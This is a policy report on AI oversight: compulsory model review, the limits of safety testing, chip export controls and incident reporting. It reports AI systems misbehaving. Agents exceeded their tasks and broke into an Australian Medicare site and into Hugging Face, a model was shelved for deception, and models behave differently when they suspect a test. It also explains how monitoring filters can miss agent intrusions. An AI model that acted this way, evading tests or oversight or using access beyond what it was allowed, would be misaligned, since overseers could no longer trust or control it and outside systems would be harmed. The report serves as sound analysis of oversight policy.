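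China's 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration before launching any public service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this covers most general chatbots. The company tests the model, or hires someone to do it, and sends the results to the regulator's provincial branch. The branch can run its own tests before the national office decides.

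A February 2024 technical document from China's national cybersecurity standards committee set the pass marks. A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. When it draws 1,000 of them at random, at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The 5% limit stops a company from passing with a model that refuses everything.

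| | United States | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is review compulsory? | No | No | Yes, for most general-purpose services offered to the public |
| Main subject | Hacking ability | Cyber, biological and chemical misuse, and loss of human control | Prohibited political content, discrimination, privacy and other legal breaches |
| Can reviewers block a release? | Not under the June 2 order | No | Yes |
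| What the public learns | Little, because the benchmark is classified | Many of the test results | Which services have completed the filing |

China's experience shows that a government can make review compulsory and still have a busy market, with 346 services on the regulator's list by the end of March 2025. It is less informative about frontier risks, because the 31 categories mostly concern what a chatbot tells the public, so a model could pass while being very good at breaking into computers.

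### The case for making review compulsory

On September 29, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, tried to get the US Senate to require reviews. He asked it to approve the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single objection can defeat (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected.

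Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) described a bill that would require developers to give a new AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department access to each frontier model at least 45 days before release. The board would set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Developers would also have to put safety plans in place and report incidents.

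Senator Brian Schatz, a co-sponsor, doubted that firms approaching the largest stock market flotations in history would regulate themselves if doing so would hurt their share price. A voluntary scheme depends most on the participation of the developer with the strongest reason to stay out, such as one that is short of money or has seen worrying results in its own tests. In a September 16 letter to Senate leaders, ARI and other groups added that companies had not been fully open about incidents with unreleased models, so voluntary transparency revealed only what the companies chose to share.

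Cruz said he shared the concerns about safety, but thought the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority and wanted a role for "independent judges". He also wanted a federal law to deal with the patchwork of state rules, and warned against legislating hastily while the United States competes with China. He said he was working on a separate bill on catastrophic risks with the Republican leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Two weeks earlier, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) had described a draft by Senate negotiators that would let the government block a model and would override state AI laws.

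Compulsory testing has supporters in both parties. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, called for it in a newspaper article on the day Cruz objected. He and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal had already proposed an Energy Department evaluation programme in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). According to Nolan, Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to do the testing so that the public can question it.

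Warner's earlier bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), would require developers to give the NSA access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. Developers that failed to do so would face a fine of at least $100,000 a day, or $36.5 million over a year, which a leading developer could afford to pay. Having to withdraw the model would be a stronger incentive to comply. The Attorney General would first give the company seven days to avoid the fine by withdrawing the model and giving the NSA access to it.

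A voluntary scheme has advantages. The first review was under way within weeks of the June 2 order, while Congress had passed no law on the subject by the end of September. Officials can change a test as soon as it becomes outdated, and engineers may speak more freely when their answers cannot be used to refuse a licence. Delaying a release also makes defenders wait for a model they could use to find flaws.

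Those advantages shrink when a voluntary review works like a licence. OpenAI waited for approval under unpublished criteria, with no right of appeal. A statute could at least set the criteria, a deadline and a route to court. It could also require developers to give access to their models without requiring the models to pass a test before release. The argument for requiring access is stronger than the argument for requiring a pass, because an authority learns something from almost any examination. Whether a model should have to pass depends on how much a test can prove.

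### What a test can show

Success in a test of ability shows that a model can do something, such as break into a simulated company network, at least under the test's conditions. Failure is weaker evidence that it can't, because the result also depends on the testers' effort and tools. OpenAI acknowledged this in its account of GPT-5.6, writing that benchmark thresholds could not capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools.

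Testing safeguards raises a different problem. Here the authority wants to know how rarely something goes wrong, and the number of trials limits what it can conclude. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer with probability p each time, independently of the other times. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still consistent with a clean run at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5%:

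(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials with no failures. If one trial fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and ruling out the same rate takes about 47,000 trials.

Even a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 is high for a popular service. The table shows how many failures could still occur each day after tests of different sizes that found no failures, if customers sent the model 100 million requests a day.

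| Trials with no failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures per day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 1,000,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 100 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate could be far lower. But a 30-day review is too short to establish that, especially if experts have to read the answers. Automatic grading allows more trials but introduces grading mistakes. If the grader misses half of all failures, the upper limit doubles to 6/n.

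The formula also assumes that the trials are a fair sample of what users will ask, but attackers choose their requests to find the weak point. Testing a model on 30,000 ordinary questions reveals almost nothing about a jailbreak that works nearly every time for those who know it. Attackers can also keep trying. If a safeguard fails once in 1,000 attempts, an attacker who tries 3,000 times has a 95% chance of at least one success, by the same arithmetic. Testers therefore spend much of their time attacking models themselves, and report how long it took to find a way through as well as how often they failed.

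### Models that suspect a test

A sample of a model's behaviour is also unrepresentative if the model behaves differently when it suspects a test. UK AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model does what its developer intends, for example by giving it an opportunity to deceive or to exceed its permissions.

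Test results could be much weaker evidence if the model suspected it was being tested. Suppose it completed 30,000 trials without a failure but suspected a test in 96% of them, leaving 1,200 in which it did not. In the worst case, the model always behaves well when it suspects a test and rarely suspects one in real use, so only those 1,200 trials count. The upper bound on its failure rate is then 3/1,200, or 1 in 400, which would allow 250,000 failures a day at 100 million daily requests.

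A model that suspects it is being tested may well act exactly as it would have otherwise, and a cautious model may suspect tests in ordinary use too. But an authority cannot tell from a clean result alone whether suspicion changed the model's behaviour, and more trials of the same kind will not help. The authority can make the tests more realistic, for instance by replaying real conversations, and compare the results with the model's behaviour once people are using it. A limited release like GPT-5.6's is useful for this comparison because people are using the model for real work.

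### When a company's own tests stop a release

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because of the results of its own tests. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

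The decision is evidence that a developer will sometimes give up a launch because of a bad result, even with competitors close behind. A company's testers also have advantages that a government lacks, because they can examine the model throughout training, compare it with its predecessors and send it back for more work. Anthropic made its own testing commitments on June 30, after the dispute over its two models, and several companies now let outside auditors in.

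The federal benchmark would probably have missed this problem because it covers only hacking, and GPT-6.1 Astra failed on honesty and on staying within its instructions. OpenAI had written the standard that the model failed, and no federal law would have stopped the company from lowering it. In November it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, and wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

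## Limiting foreign access to chips, cloud computing and AI technology

Export controls can take effect earlier than a pre-release test because they limit the chips a foreign developer can use for training. The United States has used them this way against China since 2022. In November 2026, it extended them to computing power that Chinese companies rent in third countries.

### How an export licence works

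BIS runs the controls under the Export Administration Regulations. A company that wants to send something abroad goes through five steps:

1. It classifies the item. Advanced AI chips have the code 3A090 on the US control list, and computers that contain them have the code 4A090.
2. It looks up the destination. BIS sorts countries into groups, and Country Group D:5 contains those under a US arms embargo, including China.
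3. It finds out who will receive the item and what they will do with it. Some users and uses require a licence even in a friendly country.
4. If it needs a licence and no exception applies, it sends an application to BIS, which consults other departments and can approve, add conditions or refuse.
5. It keeps records of the transaction for five years, a duty that affects about 100,000 businesses according to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*.

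Many of these duties depend on what the company knows. Under the regulations, a company that is aware something is highly likely counts as knowing it, and officials can infer this awareness when the company has deliberately avoided finding out. A seller therefore gains little by not asking who its customer's customers are.

BIS can impose a civil fine for a breach of up to $300,000 (adjusted for inflation) or twice the transaction's value, whichever is greater. On a $100 million order of chips, the maximum is $200 million. A wilful breach is a crime, and individuals can be sentenced to up to 20 years in prison. BIS can also bar a company from exporting at all.

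The controls still apply after an item leaves the United States. A foreign owner may need a licence to send it to another country or transfer it to someone else in the same country. The rules also cover many chips made abroad with American technology, which matters because Nvidia designs its chips in California but has most of them made in Taiwan.

### Chips, rented computing power and weights

A government that wants to limit a rival's AI development can control the chips, the computing power they provide or the finished model.

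| What the government controls | What this covers | What this misses |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Purchases by foreign companies, and resale if officials can trace it | Smuggling, rental of chips in third countries, and chips made by the rival itself |
| Rented computing power | Companies that use advanced chips without owning them | Small rentals, customers that hide their owners, and data centres without American technology |
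| Model weights | Transfers of a finished model to another country | Published weights, theft, and copying of a model's abilities from its answers |

Chips are easier to control than cloud computing or AI technology because few companies can make the best ones, a frontier developer needs thousands, and inspectors can count them. A model's weights fit on a few hard drives, so limiting access to them depends much more on the developer's own security.

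Until November 2026, the controls largely did not cover rented computing power. BIS concluded in a 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its regulations, and it repeated that view in 2014 (Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could therefore rent access to the same chip in Malaysia.

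### From the 2022 controls to the Diffusion Rule

On October 7, 2022, BIS restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The chip restrictions applied only to chips with both high processing power and fast connections to other chips. Nvidia then designed the A800 and H800 for China, with slower connections but almost the same processing power. A year later BIS tightened the rules, which then covered the H800.

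The revised rules rate a chip mainly by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 does about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800 (989 × 16). Exporting a chip to China generally requires a licence if its TPP is 4,800 or more. Some less powerful chips also need one if their performance is high relative to their area.

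Since November 17, 2023, BIS has also required exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the chips are going to another country. BIS restated this in May 2026, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), after exporters asked whether the requirement still applied. The guidance let "bona fide" data centre operators keep using chips they already had, but Baker McKenzie noted that BIS did not define the term.

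The doubt had arisen from the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last week. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) introduced a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips, with easier terms for close allies, and controlled the weights of some closed models for the first time. The weight controls applied to models trained with at least 10^26 operations, but exempted open-weight models and any closed model less capable than the best open one. Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of the rule, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*.

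Days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, until BIS removed most of it, including the entry for model weights, in November 2026.

In the meantime, Washington had relaxed its policy on some chips. In January 2026, through its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS began considering individual applications to sell chips such as the H200 to customers in China. Shipments of a chip to China cannot exceed half the volume sold in the United States, and the seller must check that its customer prevents unauthorised remote use. BIS capped eligibility at a TPP of 21,000, which excludes Nvidia's newer chips.

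### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The rule that removed the Diffusion Rule also restricts rented computing power. As an "interim final rule", it took effect on November 19, before the public could comment on it. The comment period runs until January 19, 2027. BIS (2026) said the aim was to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around restrictions on chip shipments.

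Under the main control, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if it knows that the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in Macau or a D:5 country, or to their subsidiaries (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). "Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, whether from a single data centre or from several that are linked so that they share work and data as one.

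The limit of 12 million TPP at one site is equivalent to about 760 H200 chips, which draw around a megawatt of electricity, a small fraction of what a large modern data centre uses. At 16 bits, these chips can perform 7.5×10^17 operations per second. A training run that uses 40% of that capacity, a fairly typical share, would take about 390 days to reach 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A Chinese developer that stays under the limit at one site therefore cannot quickly train a frontier model there.

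The developer could instead rent 700 chips from each of ten unconnected operators. Splitting one pre-training run among them would be slow, because the chips have to exchange data constantly. But answering customers' questions, running small experiments and generating attempts for reinforcement learning need much less communication between sites. These uses take up a growing share of developers' computing, so the limit leaves a substantial gap.

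The rule also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, whoever the customer is. The Commerce Department considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from this requirement if the required monthly reports are filed (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

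Another exception covers recommendation systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. These systems are commercially important and have little to do with building a frontier model. But the same chips can run both, and cloud companies generally promise not to look at their customers' work. An operator that relies on the exception therefore needs a way to confirm that a customer is not also training a language model.

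BIS closed two other ways around the controls. A product made abroad with only a small share of American parts is ordinarily exempt, but the data centre control applies however small the share. BIS also tightened the checks that chip factories must make before manufacturing advanced chips for certain designers. In 2024 the analysis firm TechInsights had found a chip made by Taiwan's TSMC inside an AI processor from Huawei, which has been barred from using TSMC since 2020.

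### A Singapore data centre under the new rule

Suppose a Singaporean company orders 1,000 H200 chips from an American supplier for its data centre in Singapore. It plans to rent them all to a Singapore-registered firm whose ultimate parent is in Shanghai.

The chips are on the control list and Singapore is one of the five countries, so the supplier needs a licence regardless of who the tenant is. If an American cloud company owned the data centre, the shipment would not need a licence on that ground. If the Shanghai company's subsidiary were buying the chips for itself, the supplier would have needed a licence even before the new rule, because of the 2023 ownership requirement.

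The rental creates a separate licence requirement. The tenant counts as Chinese because of its parent, and 1,000 chips provide 15.8 million TPP, which is over the limit. An American owner would also need a licence for this reason. The tenant could avoid the requirement by using the chips only for a shopping app's recommendations, or by renting no more than 758 of them. But if it also rents 300 chips at the operator's site in Malaysia and the two sites work as one, the chips at both sites count together.

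The supplier's duty depends on what it knows when it ships the chips. An operator could order them for a Japanese bank and rent them to the Shanghai firm's subsidiary a year later, when the supplier no longer has a say. Morrison Foerster notes that the control therefore also covers a change of use after delivery, and applies to whoever holds the chips at the time.

If the chips were already serving the subsidiary before November 19, the operator must get a licence within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions". The threat matters because BIS cannot easily fine a Singaporean company with no American assets, but it can cut off the company's supply of new chips.

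### The Nvidia affair and doubts about enforcement

US officials are examining whether Nvidia chips sold to Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company, ended up in China. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that a former Megaspeed executive helped arrange $12 billion in deals between the two companies.

McQue (2026) reports in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* that Megaspeed is also suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to its chips. Sending the chips to China without a licence would have been a breach all along, but BIS had said for years that renting out computing power was not an export. BIS makes claims in the new rule about the legal status of earlier rentals to Chinese companies, but Morrison Foerster considers those claims contestable.

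Work on the rule had started before the scandal, though the scandal may have hastened it. Months before the resignation, Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* suggested that industry might see a version as soon as September. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) nonetheless called the rule the first policy response to the scandal.

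BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". BIS still has to enforce the rule. The White House may have lost some confidence in the bureau, though neither publicly explained why other offices wrote it.

John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Others doubt the government can show whether the rule works. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that BIS gave no country-by-country evidence for choosing the five countries. It also asks why more licensing would help more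 than better enforcement of existing rules.

Enforcing the limit on rentals is harder than enforcing a ban on sales. An inspector at a data centre can count the chips, but has to rely on the operator's records to find out who used them, and the tenant may be a shell company with a nominee director. Officials could compare the chips shipped to a country with the electricity its data centres use. Each megawatt below the expected level suggests that several hundred chips are somewhere else. This method detects smuggling but not hidden tenants. The clearest sign of a hidden tenant would be a Chinese developer training larger models than its known supply of chips allows.

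The rule also gives Washington some leverage over foreign governments. According to Stan, the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and could respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or additions to the Entity List of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods.

### China's draft controls

On October 16, 2026, China proposed requiring licences to export 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Chinese company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but not to let foreigners use one through a website, app or API. Technology already made public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and new open-source exports would get simpler licensing.

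The Commerce Ministry said that most AI technology could still be exported freely and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

Whether a model is deployed abroad or only accessed from abroad depends on where its weights are stored. When a foreign customer uses an API hosted in China, the Chinese government can still have the service switched off. Another government can more easily seize or inspect a copy on a server in Singapore. The draft is therefore closer to the control on model weights that the US government abandoned than to US chip controls.

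Both sets of rules could apply to the same project. If the Shanghai company in the example wanted to run a restricted model in the Singapore data centre to serve Asian customers, it might need Chinese permission to send the weights there, and the data centre would need an American licence for the computing power.

### The dispute over distillation

A company can also benefit from a foreign model without obtaining its weights, by training its own model on the foreign model's answers, a practice called distillation. On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

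Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reports that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July. Developers everywhere do distil their own models, but the American complaint is about taking another company's answers without permission. Distillation is not itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using it to build competing models. A company whose terms are broken can usually bring a contract claim, but this is hard to pursue against a company in China that used false names.

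Sources also disagree about how much distillation has helped. An unnamed US official told Reuters that the US government considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

In February 2026, Anthropic reported in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. At 2,000 tokens per exchange, that would be about 30 billion tokens, a thousandth of the 30 trillion that a large model might learn from in pre-training. This is enough to teach a model a good deal about programming or using tools. On these numbers, distillation lets a developer get more from its chips, but the developer still needs them to train the underlying model. The count covers only what one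 American company detected, so the total could be much larger.

### Whether the controls slow China down

The best evidence that the controls work is the gap in computing capacity between the United States and China. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, so chips are the likelier constraint. Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, partly because the United States and its allies also restrict China's access to chipmaking machines. Chinese developers have also complained about the shortage. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

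Smuggling has weakened the controls, though nobody knows precisely by how much. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Even the low figure is more than ten times the number of H200s that the new rule allows at one data centre. Legally purchased chips also helped Chinese developers. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, which impressed Western developers at the end of 2024, on 2,048 H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rules.

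The controls also give Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. Running a finished model is easier than training one, so this is weaker evidence that Huawei can replace Nvidia in training. But using Huawei chips to run models does free Nvidia chips for training. Selling the H200 to China gives Chinese developers computing power that the remote-access rule is meant to deny them, though supporters argue that the sales keep those developers dependent on American technology.

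China is much further behind in computing power than in the quality of its best models, which trail by only some months. The controls have probably done more to limit how many large models Chinese developers can train and how many customers they can serve than to limit how good their best model is. The size of the effect is uncertain because no one can observe how those developers would have done with unlimited chips. The effect may grow if training the next generation of models takes far more computing power, or shrink as Huawei makes more chips.

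## Monitoring models in use and reporting incidents

Pre-release tests and export controls apply before most people can use a model. After release, a government depends mainly on others to tell it when something goes wrong. The developer, the cloud company and the customer each see part of what a model does, but they have to share very little of what they see.

### Who can see what

The developer usually has the most information about how a model is used. When someone uses the model through an app or API, the developer's servers can record each request, the answer, the account involved and any tools the model used, such as a web browser. Automatic filters search this traffic for misuse. Commonly, a small model scores every exchange and sends the most suspicious ones to a stronger model or a human reviewer. The developer can also compare accounts, which may expose an organised campaign that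 no single conversation would reveal.

Many businesses use a model through a cloud company rather than directly from its developer. The cloud company knows who is paying and how much computing they use, but it generally promises not to read their data, and the developer may not see the conversations either. The customer knows what the model was supposed to do and can see its effects on the customer's own systems. If a hospital's AI assistant enters the wrong dose in a patient's record, the hospital might notice, whereas the developer's logs would show only a plausible number. Only the user can observe an open-weight model running on a private machine.

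A government usually cannot directly observe how AI models are used or what incidents occur. It can monitor its own networks and take complaints from the public, but otherwise it knows only what companies choose or are required to tell it.

Monitoring is harder with agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps, often for hours without supervision. A filter that checks one message at a time can catch a request for help with a break-in. It has more trouble with an agent that looks for a statistic, finds the page locked, tries another address and eventually gets around the lock, because most of those steps resemble ordinary research. The agent may also act on computers whose owners have no relationship with the developer. The owners see traffic from an unfamiliar address and may not know that an AI sent it or which company to contact. UK AISI reported in December 2026 that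 frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

The number of runs also makes monitoring harder. Suppose a filter catches every harmful run but also flags one harmless run in 10,000. Over a billion runs, it would produce about 100,000 false alarms. If 200 of the runs were harmful, reviewers would have to check about 500 flagged runs for each real case. A filter that flagged fewer runs would save them work but miss some of the 200.

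### What companies must report

California, New York and the EU all require developers to report some incidents, but they differ on which incidents developers must report and how quickly.

| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | What counts | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 1, 2026 |
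| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers, to a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Critical safety incidents, with California's definition of catastrophic risk | 72 hours | January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Providers of models with systemic risk, to the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights law | "Without undue delay" | August 2, 2025 |
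| EU code of practice | Companies that signed it, to the AI Office | The same harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Voluntary, published July 2025 |

The EU code gives companies a way to show that they comply with the Act, and it replaces "undue delay" with specific deadlines. A company that has signed the code must send a first report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for the other harms.

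California's definition is much narrower than its name suggests. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a frontier model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
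- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. If an AI agent broke into a bank and stole $100 million without hurting anyone, its developer would probably have no duty to report the theft.

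A high threshold is partly justified because it keeps the Office of Emergency Services from being overwhelmed by reports of minor faults, and the Legislature was writing about disasters. But aviation regulators learn a great deal from near misses, which are far more common than crashes. California requires AI companies to report almost no near misses, since only the fourth category of incident includes cases without actual harm.

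When a reporting period starts matters as much as how long it lasts. California counts from the day the developer discovers the incident. Accounts differ on when New York's 72-hour period starts. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes a memo in which Governor Kathy Hochul counted from the company's determination that an incident had occurred. According to CIO Dive, the period in her office's announcement began when the company learned of the incident. Under the memo's version, a company could investigate for a month before determining that an incident had occurred and still meet the deadline.

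The reports can be brief. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that a report in New York must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the company was using the model internally. California requires the same four things. Neither state requires the report to name the victim, and SB 53 does not require the developer to tell the victim.

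### The Medicare breach

Early on June 19, 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had been training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it had asked the model to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities, and that the model could not find the figures, so it looked for another way to access them.

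The agent found that it could make the server carry out instructions sent through the site's public reporting page, without an account or password. It then ran commands, copied internal files and wrote its own files to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached anyone's medical records. Nobody had told the model to attack the site. The company's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, later described the breach as "not super-sophisticated".

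OpenAI did not notice the Medicare breach for weeks. In July its agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and the company began searching old training and evaluation runs for similar cases. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare case internally by August 12. On September 10 the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for cybersecurity tips from the public.

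The agency's security team opened the email almost 36 hours after it arrived and confirmed the weakness on September 15. The Prime Minister's office, Australia's AI Safety Institute and the national cybersecurity coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on September 24.

*OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI also notified three other government bodies its models had accessed: the Victorian health department on September 10, a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales on September 18 and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on September 24. The cases varied in seriousness. At the Institute, agents tried and failed to get past access controls, and what they downloaded appears to have been public.

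Kwon told a parliamentary inquiry in October that OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026), he said the company had learned that giving notice with partial information was better. Even after the delay, the first notice was inaccurate. OpenAI wrote in the September 10 email that it had found no evidence of access to credentials, but its public statement later that month listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. An early report that the company can correct is more useful than a delayed one, and SB 53 allows amended reports for this reason.

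### The delay set against each deadline

OpenAI took 83 days to tell Services Australia. Each deadline in the table runs from August 12, the latest date the company could have discovered the breach.

| Deadline | Report due by | How late the September 10 email was | Would the duty have applied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 72 hours | August 15 | 26 days | No. The law was not yet in force, and the harm was far too small |
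| EU code, 5 days for a cybersecurity breach | August 17 | 24 days | Doubtful. OpenAI did not plan to release the model, and the harm was minor and outside the EU |
| California, 15 days | August 27 | 14 days | No. Nobody was hurt, and there was no sign of catastrophic risk |

OpenAI would have missed all three deadlines, but it probably broke none of these rules. Pho had reported the same gap in California's law after the Hugging Face hack. In August, before the Medicare case became public, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

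Australian law did not fill the gap. Since May 2025, businesses above a certain size have had to report ransomware payments within 72 hours, but Mondaq's *Navigating Australia's evolving cyber regulatory landscape* notes that the same Act's scheme for reporting other cyber incidents is voluntary. Cybersecurity laws also tend to place the duty to report on the organisation that was breached. Services Australia could not have reported an intrusion it did not know about, and Kwon agreed that it might never have found out without OpenAI's email.

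A shorter deadline would have helped less than it seems. Of the 83 days, 54 passed before August 12, and a deadline counted from discovery would not have started for most or all of that time. To shorten that part of the delay, a law would have to require companies to look for incidents, for example by reviewing the logs of any agent with internet access within a week. Ax Sharma of the security firm Manifold similarly warned in Coker (2026), *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, that if a company with OpenAI's resources could not see its own agent probing an outside system as it happened, others should assume that they can't either without dedicated monitoring.

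Even a report to California might not have reached the Australian government, because SB 53 lets officials pass incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and state agencies but does not mention foreign governments. A developer's home authority will often be the first to hear about an incident abroad, so it needs an agreed way to warn its counterparts.

### Australia's response

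Albanese ordered an urgent review on the day he disclosed the breach. The resulting report, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, found both the timing and the method of OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate, but described the company's later cooperation as constructive. It also criticised the government. Agencies had well-tested procedures for malicious attacks that were not designed for unintended incidents, and officials were slow to consider what the breach meant for policy.

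On November 10 the government published the review's 18 recommendations and said it had accepted them all. One recommendation was to consider compulsory, time-limited reporting of AI safety problems, including "misaligned behaviour" (actions that a model's developer or user did not intend) as well as cyber incidents. Such a requirement would cover the Medicare breach, which falls outside California's definition. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the inquiry they would welcome a reporting duty.

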